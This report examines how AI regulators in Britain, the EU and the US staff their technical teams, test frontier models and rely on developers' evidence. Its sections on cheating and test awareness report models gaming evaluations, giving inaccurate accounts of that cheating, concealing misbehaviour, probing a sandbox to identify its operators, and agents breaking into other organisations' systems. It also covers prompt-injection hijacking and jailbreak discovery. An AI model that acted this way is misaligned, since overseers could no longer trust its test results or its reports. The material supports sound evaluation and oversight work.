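A test can also show that one part of an estimate is wrong without changing the total. Suppose AISI found that u in the invented estimate was 0.002, twice the developer's figure. The developer might answer that it had since improved its safeguards and halved q to 0.01, which would leave R at 0.004. AISI could check that claim by attacking the new safeguards, but in Britain it would again need the developer's agreement. The AI Office could demand access if it had grounds for an evaluation, and could order the developer to reduce the risk even if the developer stood by its estimate.

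## Pay and recruitment of technical staff

A regulator can make little use of a legal right to test a model if it has nobody who can do the testing. AI companies compete for the same specialists and pay them far more. In 2025 the AI Office advertised posts at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Technical staff at top AI companies could easily get packages worth at least $1 million, and a few got hundreds of millions.

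The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays better than the AI Office. Its *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed in September 2026, lists five pay levels, from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and a technical allowance makes up the rest, almost half of the total.

In the United States, most federal office staff are paid on the General Schedule, which had a ceiling of $195,200 in 2025. Agencies can offer special rates for jobs that are hard to fill, but they need special permission to exceed the ceiling, and only for a few critical posts. NIST, which houses CAISI, has its own pay bands tied to the General Schedule.

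| Employer | Date | Annual pay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 2025 | $55,000–120,000 | Salary, with very little tax |
| AISI, technical staff | September 2026 | £65,000–145,000 (about $88,000–196,000) | Salary and technical allowance; pension is extra |
| US General Schedule | 2025 | Up to $195,200 | Salary, including extra for expensive cities; pension is extra |
| Top AI companies, technical staff | 2025 | Often $1 million or more | Whole package, usually including shares |

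(The conversion uses the 2025 rate of about $1.35 to the pound.)

The table overstates the gap because it compares government salaries with whole company packages. AISI also pays 28.97% of base salary, excluding the allowance, into a pension. For its most senior researchers this is about £21,600, which brings their total to roughly £167,000. A $1 million package is worth about £740,000, more than four times as much. If half of that package were shares and the employee valued them at nothing, the remaining £370,000 would still be over twice AISI's highest total.

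Tax narrows the pay gap between AI Office officials and company engineers. For example, if an official keeps 90% of $120,000 and an engineer keeps 55% of $1 million, the engineer takes home about five times as much, compared with about eight times before tax.

AISI's senior pay has also not risen. An AISI advert from April 2025, reposted as JobLeads' *Research Engineer*, offered the same totals for the top three levels. In the 17 months between the two adverts, AISI raised base salaries and cut allowances by the same amount, so staff at these levels gained only a larger pension contribution.

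### Staff numbers and estimates of need

AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. By July 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said in July 2026 that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If AISI still had about 250 staff, CAISI had about 80 at most.

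The AI Office's staff are harder to count because published figures cover different groups. In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 people and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. In 2026 Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*), so it had probably missed its target.

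Virkkunen said that more than 40 of these people worked in the safety unit, and that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A cybersecurity background would help less in judging a risk estimate for biological weapons. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. People may have left, or the two counts may have used different definitions. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a total of 71 for the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts in these two units during 2027.

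Critics of the Commission's plans want far more staff. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 people in the two units. According to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), published by the Czech site AI Founders, eight think tanks asked in an open letter for 160 supervisory staff by 2030, more than four times the present 36. The site expects enforcement to be selective and mostly follow complaints until the team grows. It gives no calculation for the figure of 160.

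One can estimate how many reviewers the office needs by comparing it with regulators in other industries or by adding up the work. Suppose ten developers each release four important models a year, and re-estimating the risk of one model takes five people eight weeks. That makes 40 reviews of 40 person-weeks each, or 1,600 person-weeks a year. If each reviewer can spend 40 weeks a year on reviews, the office needs 40 reviewers.

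That total assumes the reviews are spread evenly over the year and can take eight weeks each. If a developer allowed only two weeks, a review would need 20 people at once, and reviewing three releases in the same two weeks would take 60. A completeness check takes far less work. If each took one person-week, one official could do all 40 in a year. The office's 36 evaluators may therefore be enough for document review but too few to re-estimate the risk of every major model.

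The office has some outside help from its panel of 60 independent scientists, and national authorities supervise most AI systems other than general-purpose models.

### Slow hiring, nationality and location

Pay is only one reason the AI Office has struggled to recruit. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector. But hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Senior posts stayed empty for longer. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant the following autumn. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific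 adviser.

The Commission also hires only EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance its staff among the 27 member states. Siddhi Pal, who studies AI talent at the think tank Interface, says the pool of European specialists is very small. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay or prefer European cities with more AI work than Brussels, such as London or Paris.

Better pay might persuade a French researcher in London to move to Brussels, or make a candidate more willing to wait. But it wouldn't make an American or Indian researcher eligible, so higher salaries alone wouldn't enlarge the small pool of people the Commission can hire.

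In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting criticism of the pace and resourcing of the AI Act's enforcement.

### Unstable leadership at CAISSI

In April 2026 the White House removed the new head of CAISI, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that some people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to that company. His successor resigned after a few months. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader, that the head of NIST was standing in, and that other staff had left.

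Two former officials said that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed news of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics worry that political staff could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

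Burns's removal is probably a serious problem for recruitment, because former employees of AI companies are among the best candidates. Someone who leaves a developer for CAISI already gives up most of their pay, and since April they also risk losing the new job within days because of their old employer. A higher salary would make up for only part of that risk. Transformer suggests that a law setting out the centre's role would make it more stable and might help it attract talent. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would set out that role in law.

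Even so, CAISI was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, Transformer wrote in July. It identified Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI, as the centre's head of AI safety.

### Why AISI recruited faster

AISI hired many more specialists than CAISI or the AI Office, though it too paid far less than the companies. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsors visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. Non-technical staff have to meet the usual civil service rules. Foreign recruits may still be unable to do some of the work, because security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and ten for the highest level.

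AISI also had more freedom in how it recruited. In 2024 it asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, for help because the specialists it wanted had firm expectations about how employers should recruit them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes these specialists as among the most heavily recruited people in their fields. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that its founders had deliberately set it up outside much of the normal bureaucracy.

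AISI's London location also helped it recruit, since specialists at companies in the city can join without moving house. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind is based in London, that British universities produce a steady supply of AI graduates, and that researchers often stay in the country where they took their degree.

Some people accepted lower pay because they wanted the work. Jade Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI in October 2023 to become AISI's chief technology officer. She says in the profile *Jade Leung* that decisions about AI need a public body that represents people and is independent of the developers. Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined partly because he thought coordination was important and under-resourced (*Why I joined AISI*). AISI also offers early access to models,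 plenty of computing power and the chance to publish. These accounts come from people who took the job, so they don't show how many others turned it down because of the pay.

AISI's experience is strong evidence that governments can hire frontier AI specialists. Pay may still matter, since AISI supplements its base salaries by up to about £70,000 a year. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025. This is a tiny sample, but it suggests that public bodies can lose staff to each other as well as to companies.

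AISI may find it harder to keep senior staff than to attract them. In October 2026 its *Current openings* page invited interest from possible research directors, and by November its website listed Irving and Yarin Gal, a research director, as former staff. *Reflections on AISI*, by a departing research leader, still recommends the institute to senior candidates, citing its unusually direct influence on policy.

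The new British government also decided in July to disband AISI's parent department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, said any such reorganisation would take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI", according to Computer Weekly.

### Special pay, industry fees and temporary staff

AISI's allowance shows how a government can pay specialists more without raising salaries for everyone. A British policy paper on the site The Republic of Agora (2025) proposes a similar approach for other technology roles, which would be counted as research spending. It accepts that salary will never be the main reason to join the civil service, but argues that pay should reach a minimum level to compete with companies. In a talk on British government hiring at the AI Engineer conference in 2026, Mulgrew likewise said that the government wants recruits who are "missionaries, not mercenaries",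 but still counted economically viable pay as part of the offer.

Below some level of pay, even a committed researcher can't afford a flat in London or childcare, so a rise makes a large difference. Above that level, another £20,000 may matter less than good colleagues or access to models. This would explain how AISI could recruit at a quarter of what companies offer. Nobody has measured where that level lies for AI evaluators.

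Special pay scales can cause trouble inside an organisation. An undated AI Safety Institute (AISI) advert, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, offers £81,000 to £117,800, so a deputy director could earn less than a researcher at AISI's fifth pay level.

Fees on developers could pay for higher salaries. Raising the pay of 100 specialists by £150,000 each would cost £15 million a year, or £3 million each if five developers split it equally. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is funded mainly by fees on the national banks it supervises, and it sets its own salaries outside the General Schedule. A reviewer might go easy on the companies that fund it, but a fee fixed by law reduces that risk because a company can't withhold the money after an unwelcome finding. Such a fee also doesn't depend on a yearly vote in the legislature, though it wouldn't remove a nationality rule or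 speed up hiring.

Secondments temporarily bring in people who remain employed elsewhere. DSIT has brought in outside experts through an exchange programme, and has a separate team that finds AI specialists for government. Secondees from universities have few conflicts of interest. A secondee from a developer would know more about how risk estimates are made, but would soon return to a company whose estimates they might have criticised.

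Short appointments suit people who would accept lower pay for two years but not for a whole career. However, they mean that a larger share of the staff is always new. Suppose a post stays empty for four months between occupants, and each new person needs six months to become useful. Then 100 posts provide about 64 useful reviewers at any time if people stay for two years, and about 84 if they stay for five. A regulator that relies on short appointments therefore needs more posts and much faster hiring.

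### Moves between regulators and industry

Temporary staff eventually need other jobs, and AI companies are the obvious employers. A reviewer who hopes to join one might avoid disputing its risk estimate, or might look harder for real faults to show their skill.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) tested these two possibilities on lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. It followed the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured how tough each case was by the share of investors' losses recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the chief executive was a defendant. On average, the results fitted the idea that lawyers who hope to move to private jobs enforce the law more aggressively to show their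 skill. There was some evidence of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators through their published CVs. More of them left for the private sector during booms, and over time regulators stayed for shorter periods, especially the better educated. Movement in both directions between regulators and the private sector was higher when enforcement was intense, which doesn't fit well with the idea that regulators go easy on banks in return for jobs. If AI follows the same pattern, governments will lose the most staff when the industry is growing fastest and releasing the most models to review.

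Both studies are observational, so people who moved may have differed from those who stayed in ways the data did not capture. The SEC result may also not apply well to AI. An SEC lawyer can impress many law firms by winning in open court, and usually doesn't go to work for the company they sued. AI evaluators have only a few large employers to choose from, and those are the companies they review. Evaluators could show their skill publicly by publishing research. AISI's staff can do this, but CAISI has stopped publishing.

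Christiano appears to have already made such a move, from a body that tests OpenAI's models to the company's board. He was CAISSI's head of AI safety in July, and he is also the OpenAI board member whose estimate of takeover risk Constantin reported. In September Matt Clifford resigned as chair of Aria, a British research funding agency, over a role at Anthropic. The chair of a parliamentary committee said that questions remained about conflicts of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Aria doesn't review risk estimates, but AISI could face the same conflicts with its own staff.

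A government could ban reviewers from joining any AI company for a year or two after they leave, but this might deter people from taking a government job that already pays a quarter of the market salary. A narrower rule could cover only the developers whose models a reviewer had assessed, and require reviewers to stop work on a company's estimate as soon as they began discussing a job with it. But there are so few frontier developers that a reviewer might have assessed models from all of them, and the narrower rule would then still bar that reviewer from joining any of them.

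## Tacit knowledge in evaluating models

An experienced evaluator who leaves a public body takes much of the skill with them, even though the test software stays. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that people acquire by doing a task and cannot fully write down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser and found that none succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Collins later distinguished knowledge that people merely haven't written down, perhaps because it is secret or seems too obvious, from skills that others can learn only through practice or by joining a community.

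Two other sociologists, MacKenzie and Spinardi, found the same thing in weapons design. In an article for The Independent, they recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory set up to design the atomic bomb, because the job would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone who wanted the bomb again would have to partly reinvent it.

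### Where judgement enters a test

Testing an AI model also takes more skill than it appears to from outside, because it involves more than setting a task and checking whether the model completes it. To test whether a model could break into a hospital's network, for example, a reviewer first has to choose a threat scenario, and someone who has never investigated a real break-in may test the wrong part of an attack. The reviewer then has to build the tools and test environment the model will use, such as a command line, a way to keep notes during a long task, and a simulated network.

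When a model fails a test, the reviewer has to work out why. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how AISI went through 6,390 transcripts (records of what a model did during a test) and found refusals and faulty use of tools. A refusal may show that a safeguard worked, and a tool fault may be the evaluators' mistake, but automatic scoring would count both as a lack of ability. In another case, AISI had misconfigured a cybersecurity task, which made it impossible to solve.

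If the model succeeds, the reviewer still has to judge whether it would succeed against a real hospital with staff watching the network, because no score is enough to determine that.

### How elicitation works

Evaluators usually begin by running the model with a simple prompt and basic tools to get a baseline. They read the failures, fix the trivial ones, and then try to improve the result. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several ways to do this: prompts that make the model break a task into parts, extra tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. Evaluators can also build a scaffold, software that guides the model through repeated steps. They should check the final set-up on new tasks, because a prompt tuned to one set of questions may not help with others.

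AISI calls this work "part science, part craft" and cites research in which the work improved a model's performance as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power would.

The improvement varies widely between tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured a cybersecurity "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than evaluators normally allow. According to *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, CAISI measured how often attackers could hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in material the agent reads. CAISI developed new attacks on one set of tasks and tried them on another.

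| Test | First set-up | Better set-up | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking an AI agent | Best existing attack | Best newly adapted attack | Success rose from 11% to 81% |
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks | 2.5 million tokens a task | 50 million | Time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | Average score rose 11.7 points |
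| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | Average score rose 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 tokens | 10 million | Average score rose 0.3 points |

Four of the five rows mostly measure spending. It takes skill to recognise that a budget is too small, but anyone with enough money can then raise it. The hijacking test comes closest to measuring skill alone, though it tests attacks on a model rather than the model's own ability. Scaffolds give some more evidence about skill. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best ones raised success on a software test by almost 40% over the best model with a basic scaffold. The gap later narrowed. None of these studies gave beginners and experts the same model and budget, so the value of expertise is less certain than the value of compute.

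The mathematics and expert-knowledge gains may also overstate what an attacker would get, because attackers often can't tell which answer is right. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and counted a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 without it. The mathematics result comes from just 12 problems.

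AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. That would make poor elicitation a bigger problem for cybersecurity estimates than for biological ones, since a laboratory experiment may take days to show whether a step worked.

### What a better score does to the estimate

Suppose a developer's threat scenario requires a break-in that would take a skilled person eight hours. Testers who stopped the model at 2.5 million tokens would conclude that it falls well short of this, while testers who allowed 50 million would conclude that it could probably succeed. The token limit alone would change the capability input from "no" to "yes", with the same model and the same tasks.

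A smaller improvement can matter when an attack has several steps. Suppose there are three independent steps, and an attacker without AI succeeds at each 30% of the time. The developer estimates from its tests that AI raises this to 40%. The chance of completing all three steps then rises from 2.7% to 6.4%, a gain of 3.7 points. If better elicitation raised the 40% to 52%, about the improvement seen in mathematics, the chance of completing all three would be 14.1%, a gain of 11.4 points over an attacker without AI. The added chance of disaster, u, and R would then both be about three times the developer's estimates.

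### Cheating

Elicitation corrects scores that are too low, but scores can also be too high because models sometimes pass a test without doing the task.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

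Evaluators can't rely on a model to tell them whether it cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked had tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. When AISI asked about suspicious actions, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of two OpenAI models. AISI therefore has people review transcripts for every capability result it publishes.

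Reading evaluation transcripts takes knowledge of the subject. CAISI asked GPT-4o to exploit a known flaw in a server by sending a specially built request that would make it hang. The model instead sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the automatic grader counted this as a success. A security specialist would see at once that the model had not exploited the flaw. But a real attacker who only wanted the server down wouldn't care, so whether to count the result depends on the threat scenario.

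In a clearer case, on a different test, GPT-5 found published solutions online and copied the answer. Its success is weak evidence that it could attack a new target, which would have no published solution.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use, and it is difficult to hide the signs that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported on an AI agent called OpenClaw that it had run in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of its computer system. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

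METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment. It also saw the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour, but took some comfort from how openly the model did so. If OpenAI's monitoring caught these faults, it would probably catch worse ones. METR added that it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

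A clean record could justify either a lower risk estimate or a higher one, depending on whether training removed the bad behaviour or taught the model to hide it. METR thinks a reviewer cannot establish which happened through a traditional test before release, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Whether only developers have the skill

von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, says that the expertise needed to govern frontier AI is "concentrated almost entirely" in the companies that regulators oversee. For knowledge of a particular model, this is largely right. The developer's staff watched the training run, saw earlier versions fail and know which behaviour the training rewarded. When METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, it relied partly on there being no important change in the model's design or training incentives.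 An outsider can't learn that from the model's answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI even had to give outside assessors a guide to setting up its own coding software.

The claim that developers have tacit knowledge that outsiders lack is much weaker for testing models. By late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems from different developers, so its staff could recognise a result that was odd for a model of that generation, while a developer's staff work mainly with their own company's models. In February 2026 AISI published an automated way of finding universal jailbreaks that worked against the best-defended systems, which suggests that outsiders can also be ahead in technique.

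Governments also have the advantage of classified knowledge about weapons and past attacks. An official who knows where real weapons programmes got stuck can tell whether a developer has tested the step that matters, but may not be free to explain any objection.

AISI's tests have uncovered vulnerabilities before release that developers had missed. Outside evaluators make mistakes too. CAISI once left an answer in a configuration file, where the models found it. On this evidence, a public body that recruits some people from industry and tests many models can match a developer at finding dangerous abilities. It is at a greater disadvantage in judging misalignment, because more of the evidence for that comes from training.

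### What evaluators can write down

Evaluators have already turned much of their practical knowledge into shared software and guidance. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, its software for running tests. Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, replaced its own system with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR built its testing platform on Inspect. In June 2026 AISI added an Engineering Playbook, which explains how to contain dangerous tests, manage access to models and run large open-weight models. Much of this was, in Collins's terms, knowledge that nobody had got round to writing down, and each new team had started from scratch.

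The guidance also covers judgement to some extent. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that ten members of an international network of AI institutes have agreed advice for outside evaluators, including how to improve elicitation. In its own checklist, AISI asks researchers to run a pilot study and report failed attempts, which saves colleagues from repeating them. But it treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as "evolving norms" and leaves them to a working group. A new evaluator probably still has to learn those parts from colleagues.

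Written advice also goes out of date. AISI used to estimate models' progress in cybersecurity with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. With a limit of 50 million, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of a large budget. An official who kept using the old limit would underestimate each new model by a wider margin. A rule to keep raising the budget until the score levels off would stay useful longer than any fixed limit, but it would cost more to follow. AISI calls its playbook "a snapshot" and plans to keep updating it.

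### AI assistants for small teams

AI can already do much of the transcript reading. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that CAISI had run too many tests for staff to read every transcript, so it had language models search them. Spot checks can easily miss cheating when it is rare. CAISI found that one model, o4-mini, had passed 5 of 498 software tasks with code that satisfied the tests but didn't properly fix the problem. Someone who read 50 of the transcripts at random would have had only a 41% chance of seeing any of these.

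AI tools can save reviewers a lot of reading time. If a person needed half an hour for each transcript, reading 6,390 of them would take about 80 working weeks. If an AI tool flagged 3% for a person to read, the reading would take less than two and a half weeks. AISI and its partners have made such tools free to use, including Inspect Scout, which CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes.

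People still have to define what the tool looks for. AISI revised its cheating detector several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on examples that people had identified by hand. A small team without experienced evaluators would have no such examples of its own, and might not notice that its tool was missing a new kind of cheating. The team could also end up using a developer's model to check that developer's work. Open-weight models avoid this dependence but are usually less capable.

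The team could check some unflagged transcripts by reading them. If it read 100 and found no cheating, the upper bound on the cheating rate among unflagged transcripts would be about 3% by the rule of three, so the other 6,198 could still include about 186 missed cases.

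## Reliance on the developer's evidence and the checking of documents

A reviewer who reads transcripts can catch a model cheating on a test, but most people who judge a risk estimate see only a report. The developer chose and ran the tests, selected the results, wrote the text and decided what to redact. Evidence against the estimate can be lost at any of these steps, even if every sentence in the report is true.

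### From the test to the regulator

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can answer questions about viruses, but never tests whether it can help someone obtain the materials. The developer can truthfully report that nothing alarming happened in its biology tests. The report will have no score for obtaining materials, and a reader can't tell whether the developer overlooked that test or avoided it.

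The conditions of a test can affect its score. If a developer tested its model with a small token budget and didn't report the budget, the score would be a real measurement, but readers would have no reason to suspect that a larger budget might raise it, as it did in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

Selecting results can lower the reported score even when every test is run honestly. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60%, and the developer gives it five versions of a 100-question test that differ only in wording. Each score has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points from chance alone, so the lowest of the five will average about 54%. A developer can also choose how to score the runs. METR published three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of treating the model's cheating, and a developer could have reported just one of them without lying.

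A write-up of results can leave out disagreement among experts. Anthropic reported that its chemistry experts disagreed about how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, but a shorter report might have said only that experts found "moderate" help. Each further summary, for executives and then for officials, has less room to describe such doubts.

California's act lets developers redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. Some redaction is clearly justified. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry, advises evaluators to withhold dangerous questions and answers, working jailbreak methods, and test questions that could end up in training data. It suggests they instead explain how they built and checked the test,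 possibly with harmless sample questions. A reader given only a score cannot judge how hard the test was.

If a warning sign had an 80% chance of surviving each of the five steps, it would reach the regulator only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Deadlines and page limits are enough to cause these losses, even when the developer is honest. A dishonest developer could also remove the warning sign deliberately at any of the five steps.

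### Models that regulators have not heard of

A regulator can ask for a report on a model only if it knows the model exists. When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only internally produces none of these signals. Such a model may also be riskier than the version on sale, because companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards and let them change code or start training runs.

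Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers an activity, then demands information, then checks compliance. To establish that a law covers an internal model, the regulator may need to know how much computing power was used to train the model, what the model can do and how staff use it. But the regulator can demand this information only after showing that the law applies.

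Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. A company could ignore the duty for years, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

Outsiders can't reliably fill the gap with their own estimates. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic wrote, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high, and that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a regulator relying on public estimates could have been wrong about which models the law covered. In this case the regulator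 would have asked about too many models, but public estimates could be too low for another company. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's correction.

An open letter to EU leaders raises the same concern about the AI Act, whose most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the signatories want the EU to be able to verify compute use and test results.

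Kwon and Casper think the EU's act probably covers most models that a company relies on internally. The act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and its preamble treats a model built into such a system as if it were on the market. That reading is untested, and even if it is right, a developer must give the AI Office a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. For an internal model, the office mainly gets a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents.

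New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years, so the state knows who the developers are but not which models they run internally. California has no register. Both states' laws require companies to review their risk assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively".

Internal models also change more often than products, because no customer needs a stable version. The EU's code of practice requires a developer to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its safety case, but the developer judges what is material. If each of twelve monthly changes raised the risk by 5%, no single change would look important, but the risk would be 80% higher by the end of the year (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80).

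Regulators have depended on companies to report their own failures. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported that a model reached other organisations' systems during testing. Google's Gemini found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test. Such reports are valuable, but they cover only the failures that a company noticed, and they give regulators no data on normal use for comparison.

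Employees may be the regulator's only source of evidence besides the developer. California protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's act.

They suggest that duties could depend on how a company uses a model, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Officials would still need the company to tell them about these uses. A limit on the total computing power used to run the model would be easier to verify, though it might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

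### The AI Office's first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. They went to providers of general-purpose models, and those whose models the act classes as posing "systemic risk" got extra questions, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents such providers.)

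Commission vice-president Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but did not name them. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. According to her account in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how developers stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

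These questions are mostly about procedures, and nothing in Virkkunen's description suggests that the office asked for test transcripts or the probability of a catastrophe. But the question about outside evaluators is well chosen, because the answer helps the office decide how much weight to give the outside tests a developer cites.

In October the requests became part of a dispute about the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. This account comes from *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and says that The Next Web had not verified the story. If the account is right, even a small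 regulator can examine and reject a developer's documents.

The refusal doesn't yet entitle the office to test a model. The office would normally have to find the formal replies inadequate as well.

By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question bears directly on a misalignment estimate, because monitoring supplies much of the evidence for it.

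In early December a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. Lawyers question whether the act covers these incidents, since it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, the office can't demand evidence from testing, where some of the most worrying behaviour has appeared.

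The office seems interested in more than checking documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations of the riskiest models.

### What state agencies receive

Developers must normally send confidential summaries every quarter to California's Office of Emergency Services and an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, describing how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. Both offices also receive incident reports. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger.

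Neither state's law makes anyone responsible for testing these claims. Kwon and Casper note that the laws call for summaries, not the underlying test data or raw logs, and that neither includes a way to verify the summaries. The agencies can pass reports on to other parts of government, but those would receive the same summaries.

### What a reader can and cannot catch

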